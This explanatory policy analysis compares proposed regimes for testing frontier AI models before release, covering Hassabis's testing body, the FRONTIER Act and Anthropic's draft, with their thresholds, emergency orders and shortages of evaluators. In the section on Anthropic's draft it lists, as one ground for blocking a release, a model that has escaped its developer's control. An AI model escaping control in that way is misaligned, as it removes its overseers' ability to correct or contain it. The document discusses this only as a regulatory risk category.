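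The body Hassabis proposes would probably test too little at first and could test too much later. In the voluntary phase, developers would help write the tests, provide most of the money and decide whether to take part. Once passing became compulsory, the same body would set the threshold, write secret tests, run them and decide who had passed. Hassabis applies the 30-day limit only to the voluntary phase. His list of tests is also open-ended and includes good practices such as watermarking images, which have little to do with whether a model is too dangerous to release.

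The FRONTIER Act leans towards too little testing before release and too much reporting afterwards. Developers would not need consent to release a model, and a verifier would judge the company's overall handling of risk. It would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which gives developers more room than Amodei's demand for high standards of safety. But the largest developers would need an annual audit and at least two reports a year from verifiers. They would also have to publish a report on each new model and, normally, produce a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models. Some of this would replace existing duties, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill is meant to displace closely related laws in states such as California, New York and Illinois.

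A provisional emergency order under the bill lapses after 45 days at most and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at the time, so officials cannot keep a model off the market simply by failing to decide. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would rule out a repeat of the export controls on Fable.

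Anthropic's draft makes blocking hardest, so it leans towards false approvals. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, is not a ground for blocking. Developers might still face many tests, because officials would want strong evidence to convince a judge and outside evaluators would review each developer regularly.

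All these schemes need skilled evaluators, and there are not enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of an OpenAI proposal in which the evaluator could not block a release, and says that most of what the scheme needs does not exist yet. The shortage would reduce testing under the FRONTIER Act, which would not require outside verification until a year after the first verifier with spare capacity got its licence. Under Amodei's regulator, models would instead have to queue for testing.
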